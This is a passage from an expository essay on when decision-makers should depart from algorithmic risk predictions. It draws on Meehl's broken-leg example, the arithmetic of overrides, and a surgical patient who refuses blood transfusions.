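# Adapting algorithmic recommendations to individual cases, and the cost to consistency, efficiency and equal treatment

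## How a recommendation built on many people is applied to one

Doctors, judges, insurers and organ-allocation bodies now decide many cases with an algorithm's help. The algorithm is usually a statistical model fitted to the records of many earlier cases. It takes recorded facts about a new case and returns a score, a probability or a piece of advice. The person deciding has only one case, and may know something about it that the records leave out, for example that the patient refuses a blood transfusion or that the hospital has no blood. When does a fact like that justify departing from the algorithm's advice, and what do people give up if they depart from it often?

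A surgical risk calculator shows how the problem arises. The American College of Surgeons runs one as a public website. A surgeon enters the planned operation and twenty facts about the patient, such as age, body mass index and high blood pressure, and the site returns predictions for nineteen outcomes within thirty days, including death. The predictions are based on more than 5.0 million operations at 874 hospitals between 2016 and 2020, according to the College's *About the ACS Risk Calculator*. Suppose the site returns a 4% risk of death for a patient who needs part of the colon removed.

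### What the 4% refers to

Bilimoria, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Development and Evaluation of the Universal ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, describe how they built the original version. They took the records of 1,414,006 patients who had operations at 393 hospitals between January 2009 and June 2012, and fitted a regression model for each of eight outcomes. Much simplified, the model for death has this form:

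log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of death. Each x is a recorded fact, such as the age group, whether the case is an emergency, or the usual risk of the planned operation. Each b is a weight, which the fitting procedure sets so that the predictions match past deaths as closely as possible. Two patients with the same x's get the same p, because the formula has no term for anything else about them.

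So the 4% is a rate in a group. If the model is well calibrated, meaning its predicted rates match the observed ones, about four in every hundred patients with that score will die within thirty days. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) likewise define an estimated risk as the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values.

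The surgical calculator is good at separating higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Among 88,334 colon-surgery patients in the 2013 data, the average predicted risk of death was 3.2% for those who survived and 29% for those who died. Even the patients who died were, on average, predicted to be much more likely to live than to die.

A patient belongs to many groups at once, and the rate depends on which group one picks. This is the reference class problem, and Barreñada and colleagues conclude from it that truly individual risks do not exist. For example, the colon patients' overall death rate was 4.0%, but the rate varied greatly with the reason for the operation, and the 2013 calculator had no field for the reason. The last column of the table gives a weighted average of the predictions that Bilimoria and colleagues report for patients who died and patients who survived.

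| Reason for colon surgery | Patients | Died within 30 days | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) | 16,329 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Enteritis or colitis | 5,056 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Tumour | 41,784 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Volvulus (twisted bowel) | 1,844 | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Other | 14,655 | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Haemorrhage | 1,263 | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| Obstruction or perforation | 5,391 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
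| Poor blood supply to the bowel | 2,012 | 25.0% | 22.5% |

For most of these groups, the predictions were close even without an entry for the reason for surgery, because other entries, such as the type of operation and whether it was an emergency, carry much of the same information. The predictions were off mainly for groups at the two ends of the range, and for diverticulitis the average prediction was well over one and a half times the actual death rate. A fact missing from the form can therefore still affect the prediction, so anyone adjusting the prediction for that fact should first check whether the other entries already account for it.

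The estimate also depends on choices the model's builders made. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 versions of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They varied the statistical method, the way of measuring the tumour, the hospital that supplied the data and the random sample of patients, then applied every version to the same 100 women. With training sets of 10,000 synthetic patients, generated from real records, the middle 95% of a woman's estimates spanned about 4 percentage points on average when only the sample varied, and 39 points when everything varied. On average, 11% of the versions gave an estimate on the opposite side of the treatment threshold from the majority.

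Some of those versions were poor models with no clinical use, so bad modelling explains part of the spread. But on average the models told malignant tumours from benign ones about equally well in both exercises, so the usual measures of quality would not have revealed the difference. Barreñada and colleagues do not want clinicians to drop such models, since a model can improve results across a population even if its estimate for any one member is unreliable.

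### From a prediction to advice

To turn a risk estimate, such as a 4% risk of death, into advice, somebody has to weigh the risk against the likely benefit. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference work, a 10% risk of death is far too high for a planned keyhole removal of the gallbladder, while a 70% risk may be acceptable for someone with a ruptured aortic aneurysm. Institutions often do this weighing once for everybody by setting a cut-off. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* points out that patients with nearly the same risk can fall on either side of a cut-off and get different treatment.

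Suppose the hospital's protocol is to offer this operation whenever the predicted risk of death is under 5%. For the patient with a 4% risk, the advice is therefore to operate. This is a population-level recommendation, meaning advice for one case based on average outcomes among many people with the same recorded features.

The 4% estimate rests on assumptions that nobody entered for this patient. The American College of Surgeons' *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a surgeon who does not know the answer to a question can leave the field at its default, usually "No". A condition that nobody has checked for therefore counts as absent. The prediction stops at thirty days because the college collects no data on later complications. The original model left out differences between hospitals, so its predictions described a typical participating hospital rather than the patient's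 own. The estimate also depends on the availability of blood. Presumably almost all the patients in the data could have had a transfusion if they bled heavily, but the calculator has no field for whether this patient could. The website's entry page, *Welcome to the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, does warn that factors outside the estimate may raise or lower the risk.

An override is any human decision that departs from the recommendation, whatever the reason. A surgeon who cancels a recommended operation because they dislike computers or misread the screen has overridden the recommendation. Tailoring is narrower, covering only overrides or adjustments that someone makes because of facts about the individual case that the recommendation did not take into account.

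If a patient has a serious risk factor that the calculator has no field for, the surgeon can raise the predicted risks by one or two standard deviations. Bilimoria and colleagues report that for one common colon operation, the average predicted risk of death was 1.2%. One standard deviation raised it to 9.6%, and two raised it to 17.9%. The size of these increases depends on how much risk varies among patients who have that operation, not on anything known about the particular risk factor. Surgeons cannot use the adjustment to lower a prediction, even when they know something favorable about the patient.

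Eighty surgeons scored ten written cases on a five-point scale. On each case, between 80% and 100% of them scored within one point of the most common answer, which counted as agreement. Bilimoria and colleagues acknowledge having no quantitative evidence that the adjusted risks are more accurate.

Adjustments would still be needed even if the algorithm had a field for every fact that might matter, because some facts are too rare or too seldom recorded for it to have learned their effect. These are called long-tail facts. If a condition affects one surgical patient in 10,000, for example, the 2013 data would contain about 141 patients with it. At the overall death rate of 1.3%, about two of them would have died, which is too few to estimate a reliable weight for the condition.

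Many types of operation are also rare. The 2013 data covered 2,805 types, and 1,248 of them (44%) had too few cases for the calculator to report any risk. Those 1,248 types accounted for under 1% of the patients.

Paul Meehl's broken leg, the standard example of a rare fact that makes a statistical prediction inapplicable, also belongs in the tail. But a fact that is common in the world can still be rare in the data. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) mentions image classifiers that learned from patients of mixed ages and then failed badly on X-rays of children's wrists, where the growing bone looks different. If nobody records a fact, a larger dataset of the same kind will not help.

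### Three kinds of correction

Engineers and lawyers call the surgeon in this example a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in a particular algorithmic decision. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, lists nine reasons lawmakers might want such a person, including to have somebody to hold accountable and to preserve jobs. The most obvious reason is to correct the algorithm, which the article divides into three tasks.

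Error correction deals with output that is factually wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system, MIDAS, to flag people for benefit fraud and send questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread. If no answer came, the agency began taking money from the person's wages and tax refunds without anyone having looked at the case. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, and the figure was still 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The people wrongly flagged had not committed fraud, so they needed the finding corrected rather than an exception from a sound rule.

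Situational correction deals with output that is right in general but wrong in a particular context. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, which is reasonable for most patients. The assumption fails if the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who objects to transfusion, and it fails for everybody in a clinic that has no blood. A physician who knows this should question the estimate and then change either the estimate or the treatment. The calculator is working correctly in such a case. The surgeon filled in every field correctly, and about four in a hundred patients with those entries do die, but this patient differs in a relevant way from the patients behind that figure.

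Bias correction addresses output that may fit the data but still reflect a systemic bias contrary to social values. The example given is facial recognition, which makes more mistakes with Black women than with White men. Crootof and colleagues suggest that concern about unequal treatment may have led lawmakers in the European Union and Colorado to require a human to verify the matches. The example fits the definition a little awkwardly, since every mistaken match is also a factual error. The bias lies in the pattern of errors across groups, which a reviewer who sees one match at a time may never notice.

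Only situational correction is tailoring. It deals with facts the calculator has no field for, whereas correcting an error means changing a wrong entry. If the surgeon discovers that the patient has diabetes and the diabetes field is set to "No", she changes the entry and runs the calculator as usual. But the calculator has no field for refusing blood, so if she discovers that the patient will refuse it, she has to decide for herself how far the recommendation still applies.

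### What is at stake in tailoring

Crootof and colleagues argue that tailoring matters most in systems meant to put individualised fairness ahead of efficiency or treating like cases alike. They mention criminal sentencing guidelines, which save time but omit some mitigating factors, so judges sometimes depart from them. They also warn that tailoring is easy to take too far. Every case is unique in some way, but that does not justify "overturning generally applicable recommendations in all circumstances". They argue that if tailoring becomes the default, a system loses the fairness of treating like cases alike, the efficiency of general recommendations and, if the human makes mistakes, the accuracy of a good algorithm.

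The risk calculator returns the same figure for the same entries, whoever types them in. If surgeons adjust that figure freely, they may assign risks of 4% and 10% to two patients with identical records, and under the hospital's protocol only one of the patients gets the operation. A general recommendation also saves surgeons from working out each patient's risk from scratch, and routine tailoring brings that work back.

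As Crootof and colleagues say, a surgeon's adjustments do not always reduce accuracy; if they are right, the surgeon does better than the calculator alone. Nor do adjustments always undermine like treatment, although Crootof and colleagues do not qualify that loss in the same way. If one of the two patients is at greater risk for a reason the form does not capture, the patients are not alike, and giving them different figures is not unjust. Adjusting still reduces efficiency, however, because it takes time even when the surgeon is right.

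None of this settles what the surgeon should do about the patient with the 4% risk. Crootof and colleagues do not say which facts justify departing from a recommendation. A refusal of blood might be enough, for example, while a vague impression of frailty might not. They also do not say whether the surgeon, the patient, a committee or a court should judge that, or how many exceptions a hospital can make before it effectively has no protocol.

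## Which facts justify departing from a prediction

Discussion of this question usually starts with Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl asked whether clinicians or formulas predict people's behaviour more accurately when both have the same information, and he sided with the formulas. But he also gave an example in which it would clearly be right to ignore the formula, and clinicians and statisticians have argued ever since about how widely that exception applies.

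### The broken leg

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) retell the story of a sociologist whose formula for predicting cinema attendance gives a certain professor a 0.84 chance of going on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast. The 0.84 no longer applies, and this is clear without further research.

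The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the sociologist's sample contained none. Meehl explained in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, why the sociologist is so sure of the effect even so. A broken leg belongs to the larger class of injuries that stop people moving about, a trip to the cinema belongs to the larger class of activities that require moving about, and everybody has plenty of experience of how those two classes are related.

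Clinicians liked the example because their own patients also seemed to have something special about them that a formula would miss. Meehl thought most of these cases were very different from a broken leg, and the 1957 paper gives four differences. A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone who checks can establish almost without error. People of every school of thought agree that it nearly always goes with immobility, and a huge number of cases support this. Its effect does not reverse from one kind of person to another, so it keeps both professors and plumbers at home. Predicting from it requires only the sort of knowledge a family doctor has, not a doubtful theory.

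A therapist who expects a patient to drop out of treatment because of a buried hostility to authority could be right, but has much less reason for confidence than the sociologist had. Another therapist might interview the same patient and find no hostility. Plenty of hostile patients presumably stay in treatment anyway, and the hostility might even help some of them. The prediction also depends on a theory of personality that many psychologists reject.

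Most facts that a surgeon notices fall between these two. A patient's refusal of blood is easy to establish, and the physiology of blood loss is not in dispute. But refusing blood leads to death less reliably than a broken leg keeps someone home for the evening, because most operations do not involve heavy bleeding. A vague impression that the patient is frail ranks lower, since two surgeons may disagree about whether it is true. The four marks help to rank such facts, but they do not show how strong a fact must be before it should change the decision.

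### How far the fact has to move the chance

Meehl's 1957 paper discusses a patient called Jones, who has a 0.75 chance of success in treatment according to the formula. If a clinician wants to withhold treatment because of a further fact about Jones, Meehl's condition is that treatment must succeed less than half the time among patients like Jones who share that fact. A fact that lowers Jones's chance only to 0.60 is not enough, because treatment is still more likely to succeed than to fail.

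The one-half comes from treating the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. In general they are not. Let b be the benefit of treating someone for whom the treatment works, and c the harm of treating someone for whom it fails, and count not treating as zero. If the chance of success is p, the expected gain from treating is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero only if

p > c / (b + c)

When b and c are equal, the threshold is one half. When a failed treatment does three times as much harm as a successful one does good, the threshold is 0.75, which is exactly Jones's predicted chance of success, so any reliable fact against success, however weak, would justify withholding treatment. When the harm is only a third of the benefit, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the clinician needs a very strong fact to justify withholding treatment.

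A clinician can use odds to work out how strong a fact must be to justify departing from the prediction. A 0.75 chance means three successes for every failure. To lower the odds to one success per failure, the fact must be at least three times as common among patients who fail as among those who succeed. To lower them to one success for every three failures, a threshold of 0.25, it must be at least nine times as common. The clinician has to make these comparisons among patients with the same recorded features as Jones, to avoid counting those features twice.

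The hospital protocol in the surgical example works the same way. Its 5% limit on the risk of death requires a chance of survival above 0.95, which implies that c is 19 times b if survival counts as success. For a patient with a 4% risk, a fact only 1.26 times as common among patients who die as among those who survive would reverse the advice. Such a fact is much weaker evidence than a broken leg, but it is decisive here because the prediction was already near the threshold. It would change nothing for a patient with a 1% risk.

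Near a threshold, even weak facts can change the recommendation, but the options there are almost equally good, so a wrong choice does little harm on average. The four marks are most needed when someone confidently overrides a confident prediction. Suppose that a clinician who sees a certain trait in a patient is right 70% of the time, and that treatment fails for 60% of people with the trait and 25% of people without it. If the clinician sees the trait in Jones, the chance that treatment will fail is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.25, or just under 50%. Although the clinician is usually right about the trait, and treatment usually fails for people who have it, treating Jones would still be very slightly the better choice.

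### Counting the mistaken overrides

The discussion so far concerns one patient and one fact, but a hospital that lets its staff override the formula has to consider all the overrides together, including the bad ones.

Suppose a formula recommends treatment in 1,000 cases, and treatment would succeed in 750 of them. Twenty of the patients have a broken-leg fact, and treatment would fail for all of them. A human reviewer spots 18 of the 20 and withholds treatment. If giving a treatment that fails and withholding one that would have succeeded count as equal mistakes, following the formula in every case gives 750 correct decisions, and the reviewer raises that to 768.

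Suppose the reviewer also overrides some of the other 980 cases on hunches that carry no information. Treatment would succeed in 750 of these cases and fail in 230, so an uninformed override turns a correct decision into a wrong one about 76.5% of the time and a wrong decision into a correct one about 23.5% of the time. Each override therefore loses about 0.53 correct decisions on average. About 34 of them, or one in every 29 of these cases, would cancel the gain of 18 correct decisions, even for a reviewer who is excellent at spotting broken legs.

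At that point the reviewer has made 52 overrides, and about 26 of them were right. Meehl's condition applies here to the whole set of overrides instead of to one fact. If the mistakes are equally bad, more than half of the overrides must be right for overriding to help. Hunches that carry some information do less damage. For example, if treatment would succeed for 60% of the patients the reviewer picks on a hunch, each override loses only 0.2 correct decisions on average, and it takes 90 of them to cancel the gain.

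The result depends heavily on the costs, as the table shows for the same 1,000 cases. The last column gives the number of uninformed overrides that would cancel the benefit of the 18 good ones.

| Harm of a failed treatment, compared with the benefit of a successful one | Treat if the chance of success is above | Uninformed overrides that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 25% | 9 |
| Equal | 50% | 34 |
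| Three times | 75% | 882 |

In the bottom row, treating all 1,000 patients brings no net benefit, because the harm to 250 people cancels the good done to the other 750. Withholding treatment from an ordinary patient then does almost no harm on average, so it matters little if the reviewer is careless. In the top row, treatment does little harm when it fails and much good when it works, so nine careless exceptions are too many. A hospital therefore has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before it can set a sensible limit on overrides.

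Grove and Meehl use similar arithmetic to argue that clinicians' broken-leg exceptions are usually mistaken in practice. Clinician and formula are equally accurate in the cases where they agree, so any overall difference must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were right in most of those, they would beat the formula overall. They clearly did so in only eight of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl had collected, while the formula did better in 64 and the two were roughly level in the other 64.

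The conclusion is too strong for the evidence. If the clinician and the formula are equally accurate in a study, the clinician must have been right in about half of their disagreements. That does not justify overriding the formula, but it does not show that most overrides were wrong. The argument also includes clinicians who never saw the formula's prediction and so could not have meant to override it. Grove and Meehl themselves say that many disagreements, perhaps most, arise because the clinician weights ordinary facts wrongly or inconsistently, not because of a special fact. A few good broken-leg exceptions could be hidden among these, just as 18 good overrides disappear among 34 bad ones.

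If clinicians make good exceptions but misjudge ordinary cases, telling them to stop making exceptions could make them less accurate. Grove and Meehl suggest teaching clinicians that the formula usually does better than they do, but that they can occasionally improve on it when a fact is as clear-cut as a broken leg, provided they set a high threshold for exceptions. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether such exceptions improve accuracy.

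Clinicians often believe that their exceptions improve results. Grove and Meehl's explanation is that people remember the formula's mistakes they could have prevented and forget the mistakes they would have added. A surgeon who cancels an operation and later hears that a similar patient died will remember it, but will have no such memory of a patient who would have come through the cancelled operation well.

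An experiment in university admissions shows that a fact can make a case look special without justifying an exception. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how the psychology department at the University of Oregon began to screen out graduate applicants whose grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. In the first year, Dawes secretly passed on to the admissions committee any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a particular strength that the grades and scores did not reflect. The other members did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every such applicant, there was another above the cut-off with a comparable strength and better scores.

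The committee's ratings do not show how the rejected applicants would have done as students, so the experiment cannot rule out that some of them were real exceptions. But it does illustrate that an unusual strength counts in an applicant's favour only in comparison with people who lack it, which is easy to forget when looking at one file. Where places are limited, whoever makes an exception has to consider who else has the same claim.

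### Where exceptions come from

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) describes four technical reasons why a rule learned from data fails for some people. The paper uses them to support a proposed legal right, but they also help show what kinds of exception a person can hope to catch. It points out that exceptions are not always the kinds of people who are scarce in the data. If they were, it would be fairly easy to predict who they are.

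Partial observability is the cause closest to the broken leg. The data contain two types of case that the recorded features do not distinguish, so the model treats both in the way that suits one. Cen and Raghavan's example is a computer science department that admits graduate students purely on their undergraduate subject and grades. It may turn away a capable applicant who studied something else and then spent years working in the field. Anyone who reads the CV can see that experience. It is private information, meaning that the person deciding can observe it and the algorithm cannot.

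Some relevant facts are unavailable to both the formula and the interviewer. Dawes and colleagues give the example of a prisoner released on parole, whose future may depend on which old friends he happens to meet in his first days out. No interviewer can know that on the day of the hearing, so the formula's failure to predict the outcome does not show that a human could have done better.

Cen and Raghavan use "sampling bias" to mean that one type of case appears less often in the data than others. They imagine a medical condition that occurs only once in a dataset drawn from the general population. Getting that patient wrong barely changes the average error that a model is trained to minimize. (The condition may just be rare, and the sample not biased in the ordinary sense.) A doctor can easily notice that a patient has the condition, and may know that the model was trained on very few such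 cases. The doctor then has a reason to distrust the prediction, but still doesn't know whether the true risk is higher or lower. Judging that requires knowledge from elsewhere, such as the physiology of the disease, and how good that knowledge is depends on the same things that made the broken leg convincing.

As Grove and Meehl point out, rare facts may each affect very few people but together affect a good many. Adding a field for each fact does not solve the problem, because the number of possible combinations grows too fast. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, and as more facts are added, most groups will be too small to give a stable rate.

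Distribution shift means that the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. Cen and Raghavan's example is a model trained on American criminal justice data and then used in Britain. A judge would notice this difference at once, but it applies to every case, so it gives no reason to make an exception for one defendant. The sensible response is to stop using the model or retrain it on British data. A clinic that has no blood is in much the same position until the shortage ends. Slow change is harder to see. If patients gradually become older, or surgical technique improves, no single patient looks unusual, and only comparing predicted and actual results over many cases will show that the model is out of date.

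The remaining cause is limited model capacity, where the model is too simple for the pattern in the data. Suppose five equally large groups of patients, ordered from very thin to very heavy, have death rates of 6%, 3%, 2%, 3% and 6%. If the model can only fit a straight line, the best fit is a flat line at 4%, which underestimates the risk for patients at both ends and overestimates it for everyone in between. The patient's weight is recorded correctly, so there is no missing fact to discover. The outcome won't reveal the error either, because a very thin patient will probably survive whether the true risk is 4% or 6%. A surgeon might know from the medical literature that very thin patients do badly, but cannot tell from one case whether the model already accounts for this.

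A person looking at a single case is therefore best able to catch exceptions caused by unrecorded facts or rare conditions. The other two causes require someone to look at many cases at once, and case-by-case overrides are a poor substitute for fixing the model.

Cen and Raghavan's argument would leave even less room for human judgment. They argue that decision-makers who could identify a rule's exceptions in advance could correct the rule for those people, and so would already know the right decisions and not need the algorithm. But this holds only for someone who could identify every exception. The sociologist who knows that the professor in a leg cast will stay home still needs the formula to predict who else will go to the cinema.

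### Whether the scoring decides the contest

Meehl's case for formulas depends on counting how often formulas and clinicians are each right. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives a short mathematical argument that this way of counting determines the result before anyone makes a prediction.

Each case has recorded data x and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster gives a prediction p, and a scoring function S(p, y) measures how bad that prediction turned out to be. The forecaster's final mark is the average over all N cases. By Meehl's rules the forecaster may use only the recorded data, so two cases with the same x must get the same prediction. The cases can then be sorted into groups with identical data. Let nₓ be the number of cases in a group, and qₓ the fraction of them in which the event happened. The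 average score becomes

Sum over all groups of (nₓ / N) × [ qₓ × S(p, 1) + (1 − qₓ) × S(p, 0) ]

The only information about an individual left in this expression is their group. To get the best average, the forecaster chooses the best p for each group separately, and that choice depends only on the group's rate qₓ and the scoring function.

With the Brier score, a common measure that squares the difference between prediction and outcome, the part in square brackets works out as

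(p − qₓ)² + qₓ(1 − qₓ)

The second term doesn't depend on p. The first is smallest when p equals qₓ, so the best prediction is the group rate. Among patients like Jones, 75% of whom succeed, predicting 0.75 for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.1875. If a clinician raises the prediction to 0.95 for half of them and lowers it to 0.55 for the other half, based on hunches that carry no information, the average penalty rises by 0.04, to 0.2275.

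Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that the choice of measure determines the best way to act. On this view, a contest that people judge by statistics is "rigged", so it is no surprise that statistical methods win.

Even if predictions are scored by averages, the argument for following a formula also assumes that the formula estimates group rates well and that clinicians do not estimate them better. The derivation identifies the best possible prediction, which someone could calculate only after seeing all the outcomes. A real formula has to estimate the group rates from past cases, and it may do so badly. Twenty yes-or-no entries on a form would make more than a million groups, so even the 1.4 million operations behind the original surgical calculator would be too few to look up a rate for each. Recht acknowledges that missing data, badly chosen features and changing populations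 can all ruin a formula, and that some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades after they have stopped working well. The mathematics does not rule out an experienced clinician estimating a group's rate better than a poor formula does, and researchers had to compare the two to find that clinicians seldom do.

The other assumption is that the clinician and the formula have the same data. If the clinician can also see a fact z that the formula lacks, the clinician can split each group into people with z and people without it, and predict a different rate for each. In the 1,000 cases above, a formula that predicts 0.75 for everyone has a Brier score of 0.1875. A clinician who recognises all twenty broken legs and still predicts the average for each group, 0 for those twenty and 0.765 for everybody else, scores 0.176, which is better. The derivation rules out only a human who beats the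 best formula without having more information than the formula uses.

Meehl gave much the same answer in 1954. He accepted that a clinician may notice something unusual that the statistical methods of the day would miss. But he held that "always the actuary will have the final word," because someone can record each claim that a patient is different, wait for the outcome and count how often such claims come true. If the clinician predicts these cases less accurately than the statistical table, Meehl saw no reason to accept the clinician's exceptions.

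The reply has force even when the facts are rare. One patient has a strange allergy, another has just lost a spouse, and a third has an anatomical oddity that appears in no textbook. There will never be enough patients of any one of these kinds to calculate a rate. But all the cases that Dr Smith judges to be different can be grouped together, and after some years there may be enough of them to measure how often Dr Smith is right. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) takes a comparable approach to college advising, testing whether and how advisers working with an algorithm use information it lacks.

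Scoring overrides has practical limits, though. A short record is weak evidence of skill, because a surgeon whose overrides were no better than coin tosses would still have about a 6% chance of being right in at least 14 out of 20. An override can also destroy the evidence needed to judge it. If the surgeon cancels the operation, nobody learns whether the patient would have survived it. Dawes and colleagues discuss a similar criticism of a study of violence on a psychiatric ward, where the staff's predictions may have been good but led to precautions that stopped patients from becoming violent. They dismiss this as speculation, and they are right that one can always invent such an excuse for a poor result. But the problem does arise whenever a prediction affects what happens next. To score the surgeon's objections properly, the hospital would have to record them and operate on some of the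 patients anyway, which it could hardly justify if the objection was anything like a broken leg.

Nobody needs to score a clinician's record when the reason for departing from the formula is a true broken leg, because we already know from general experience what happens to people in hip casts. Scoring matters for claims that lack this kind of support. A clinician who can offer neither a plain fact nor a good record has given no reason to depart from the formula.

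Dawes and colleagues point out that when a person with extra information predicts better than a formula, the formula might have won if it had been given the same information. In one study, a specialist who had examined intensive care patients predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than such judgments at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. Dawes and colleagues recommend adding whatever clinicians think important to the model, even a subjective impression, and testing whether it improves the predictions. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable, pathologists' overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long patients lived. But a formula that combined the same pathologists' ratings of nine separate features predicted survival with some success, so the pathologists had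 seen something useful in the slides but combined it badly.

This works for facts that recur often enough for a model to learn their weight. It will work for more facts as models become able to read free text such as clinical notes. A person will still have to notice plain facts that are too rare for any dataset and reason about them from general knowledge, as the sociologist did.

Recht's other objection to Meehl, that people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them than about the average, does not depend on who predicts better. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a related point in 1942. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, because he is certain either to reoffend or to go straight, and complete knowledge of his life would show which. But nobody has that knowledge when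 the decision is due. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to arguments of this sort that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's past experience would be as useless as the statistician's tables.

Grove and Meehl make the same point with two six-chamber revolvers, one loaded with five bullets and the other with one. A prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once will either live or die, but it would be absurd to call the odds irrelevant because the prisoner plays only once. Caring about one person's fate is a reason to want the best available estimate for that person, and without further facts, that estimate is the group rate.

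Recht's argument about what the score leaves out is stronger. Meehl's contest requires a short list of outcomes that somebody has agreed to record, and doctors and judges often consider benefits that are not on the list. Better prediction cannot make up for that, because the score measures only how well a forecaster predicts the recorded outcome. In the surgical data, a Jehovah's Witness who survived the thirty days because the surgeon gave a transfusion against the patient's will would count as a success.

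## Patient refusal, personal values and missing resources

A patient with a predicted 4% risk of death tells the surgeon that she is a Jehovah's Witness and will not accept blood. Another patient with the same predicted risk would accept blood, but the hospital has run out. Crootof and colleagues class both cases as situational correction. The surgeon should still handle them differently, because a fact about a case can affect a decision in three ways.

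A fact can change the predicted outcome, what an outcome is worth to the person, or which options are available. In the example of Jones, treatment was worthwhile if the chance of success p was above c / (b + c), where b is the benefit of a treatment that works and c the harm of one that fails. Severe anaemia changes p because it makes a patient more likely to die. A singing career changes c because a small risk of permanent hoarseness matters more to a professional singer than to most people. If the only surgeon who performs the keyhole version of an operation is away, that version is unavailable and only the remaining treatments need comparing.

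### Recalculating the risk without blood

The 4% is an average over patients who turned out not to need blood and patients who did, nearly all of whom presumably got it. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 patients with these entries need a transfusion. The table uses invented death rates to show what happens if none of those 100 gets a transfusion.

| | Patients | Deaths with blood available | Deaths without blood |
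|---|---|---|---|
| Do not need a transfusion | 900 | 27 | 27 |
| Need a transfusion | 100 | 13 | 33 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 60 (6%) |

In general, going without blood adds this much to the risk:

t × (d₀ − d₁)

Here t is the chance of needing a transfusion, d₁ is the death rate among patients who need one and get it, and d₀ is the death rate among those who need one and go without. In the table, the increase in risk is 0.10 × (0.33 − 0.13), or two percentage points. If only 2% of patients needed blood, the risk would rise from 4% to 4.4%. If 20% needed it, the risk would double to 8%.

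The calculator supplies none of these three numbers, so the surgeon has to look elsewhere. The hospital's own records may show how often the operation leads to a transfusion. Studies of patients who declined blood can help estimate the danger of going without one. In 2002, Jeffrey Carson and colleagues reported on surgical patients who had declined blood and whose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, had fallen well below the normal minimum of about 12 grams per decilitre. None of those with a level between 7.1 and 8.0 died within thirty days, but about a third of those with a level between 4.1 and 5.0 did.

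The 4% remains correct for hospitals that can give blood. The surgeon simply cannot use it for an operation without blood.

The recalculated risk is 6% for both patients, but they have different options. The patient in the hospital without blood can wait for a delivery or move to another hospital, which brings the risk back to 4%. A delivery wouldn't help the Jehovah's Witness, but her surgeon can treat any anaemia with iron beforehand, use drugs and techniques that limit bleeding, or collect the blood she loses and return it to her. Witnesses disagree about whether that last method is acceptable, so the surgeon has to ask her.

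The hospital's protocol is to operate only when the risk is under 5%, and a surgeon who applied it mechanically to the new figure would cancel both operations. That could be a bad mistake. If the disease kills 20% of patients who do not have surgery, for example, operating without blood at a 6% risk is much safer than not operating. The Witness has refused only a transfusion, and she should not lose the operation because of a cut-off designed for ordinary patients.

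The recalculation so far counts every survivor as an equal success, but the Witness may not. Among patients who need blood, 87% survive with it and 67% without it. If she values survival without a transfusion at 1, death at 0 and survival after a transfusion at v, then refusing is better for her when 0.87 × v is less than 0.67, which means v is below about 0.77. Many Witnesses would reject this calculation altogether, because they believe God forbids them to accept blood and they do not weigh that duty against a survival rate. The surgeon doesn't need her to name a value for v, because her right to refuse does not depend on the result.

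### Why a refusal binds the doctor

In most legal systems, a doctor may treat a competent adult only with informed consent, which means that the patient agrees after learning about the treatment, its risks and the alternatives. The patient may also refuse. The doctor should tell the patient the algorithm's prediction as part of this information, but the prediction does not give the doctor the authority to decide for the patient.

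Georgette Malette arrived unconscious at an Ontario hospital in 1979 after a car crash, carrying a signed card that refused blood under any circumstances. The doctor, David Shulman, believed she would die without a transfusion and gave her one. She recovered and sued. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of 20,000 Canadian dollars for battery, although Shulman had not been negligent and may well have saved her life.

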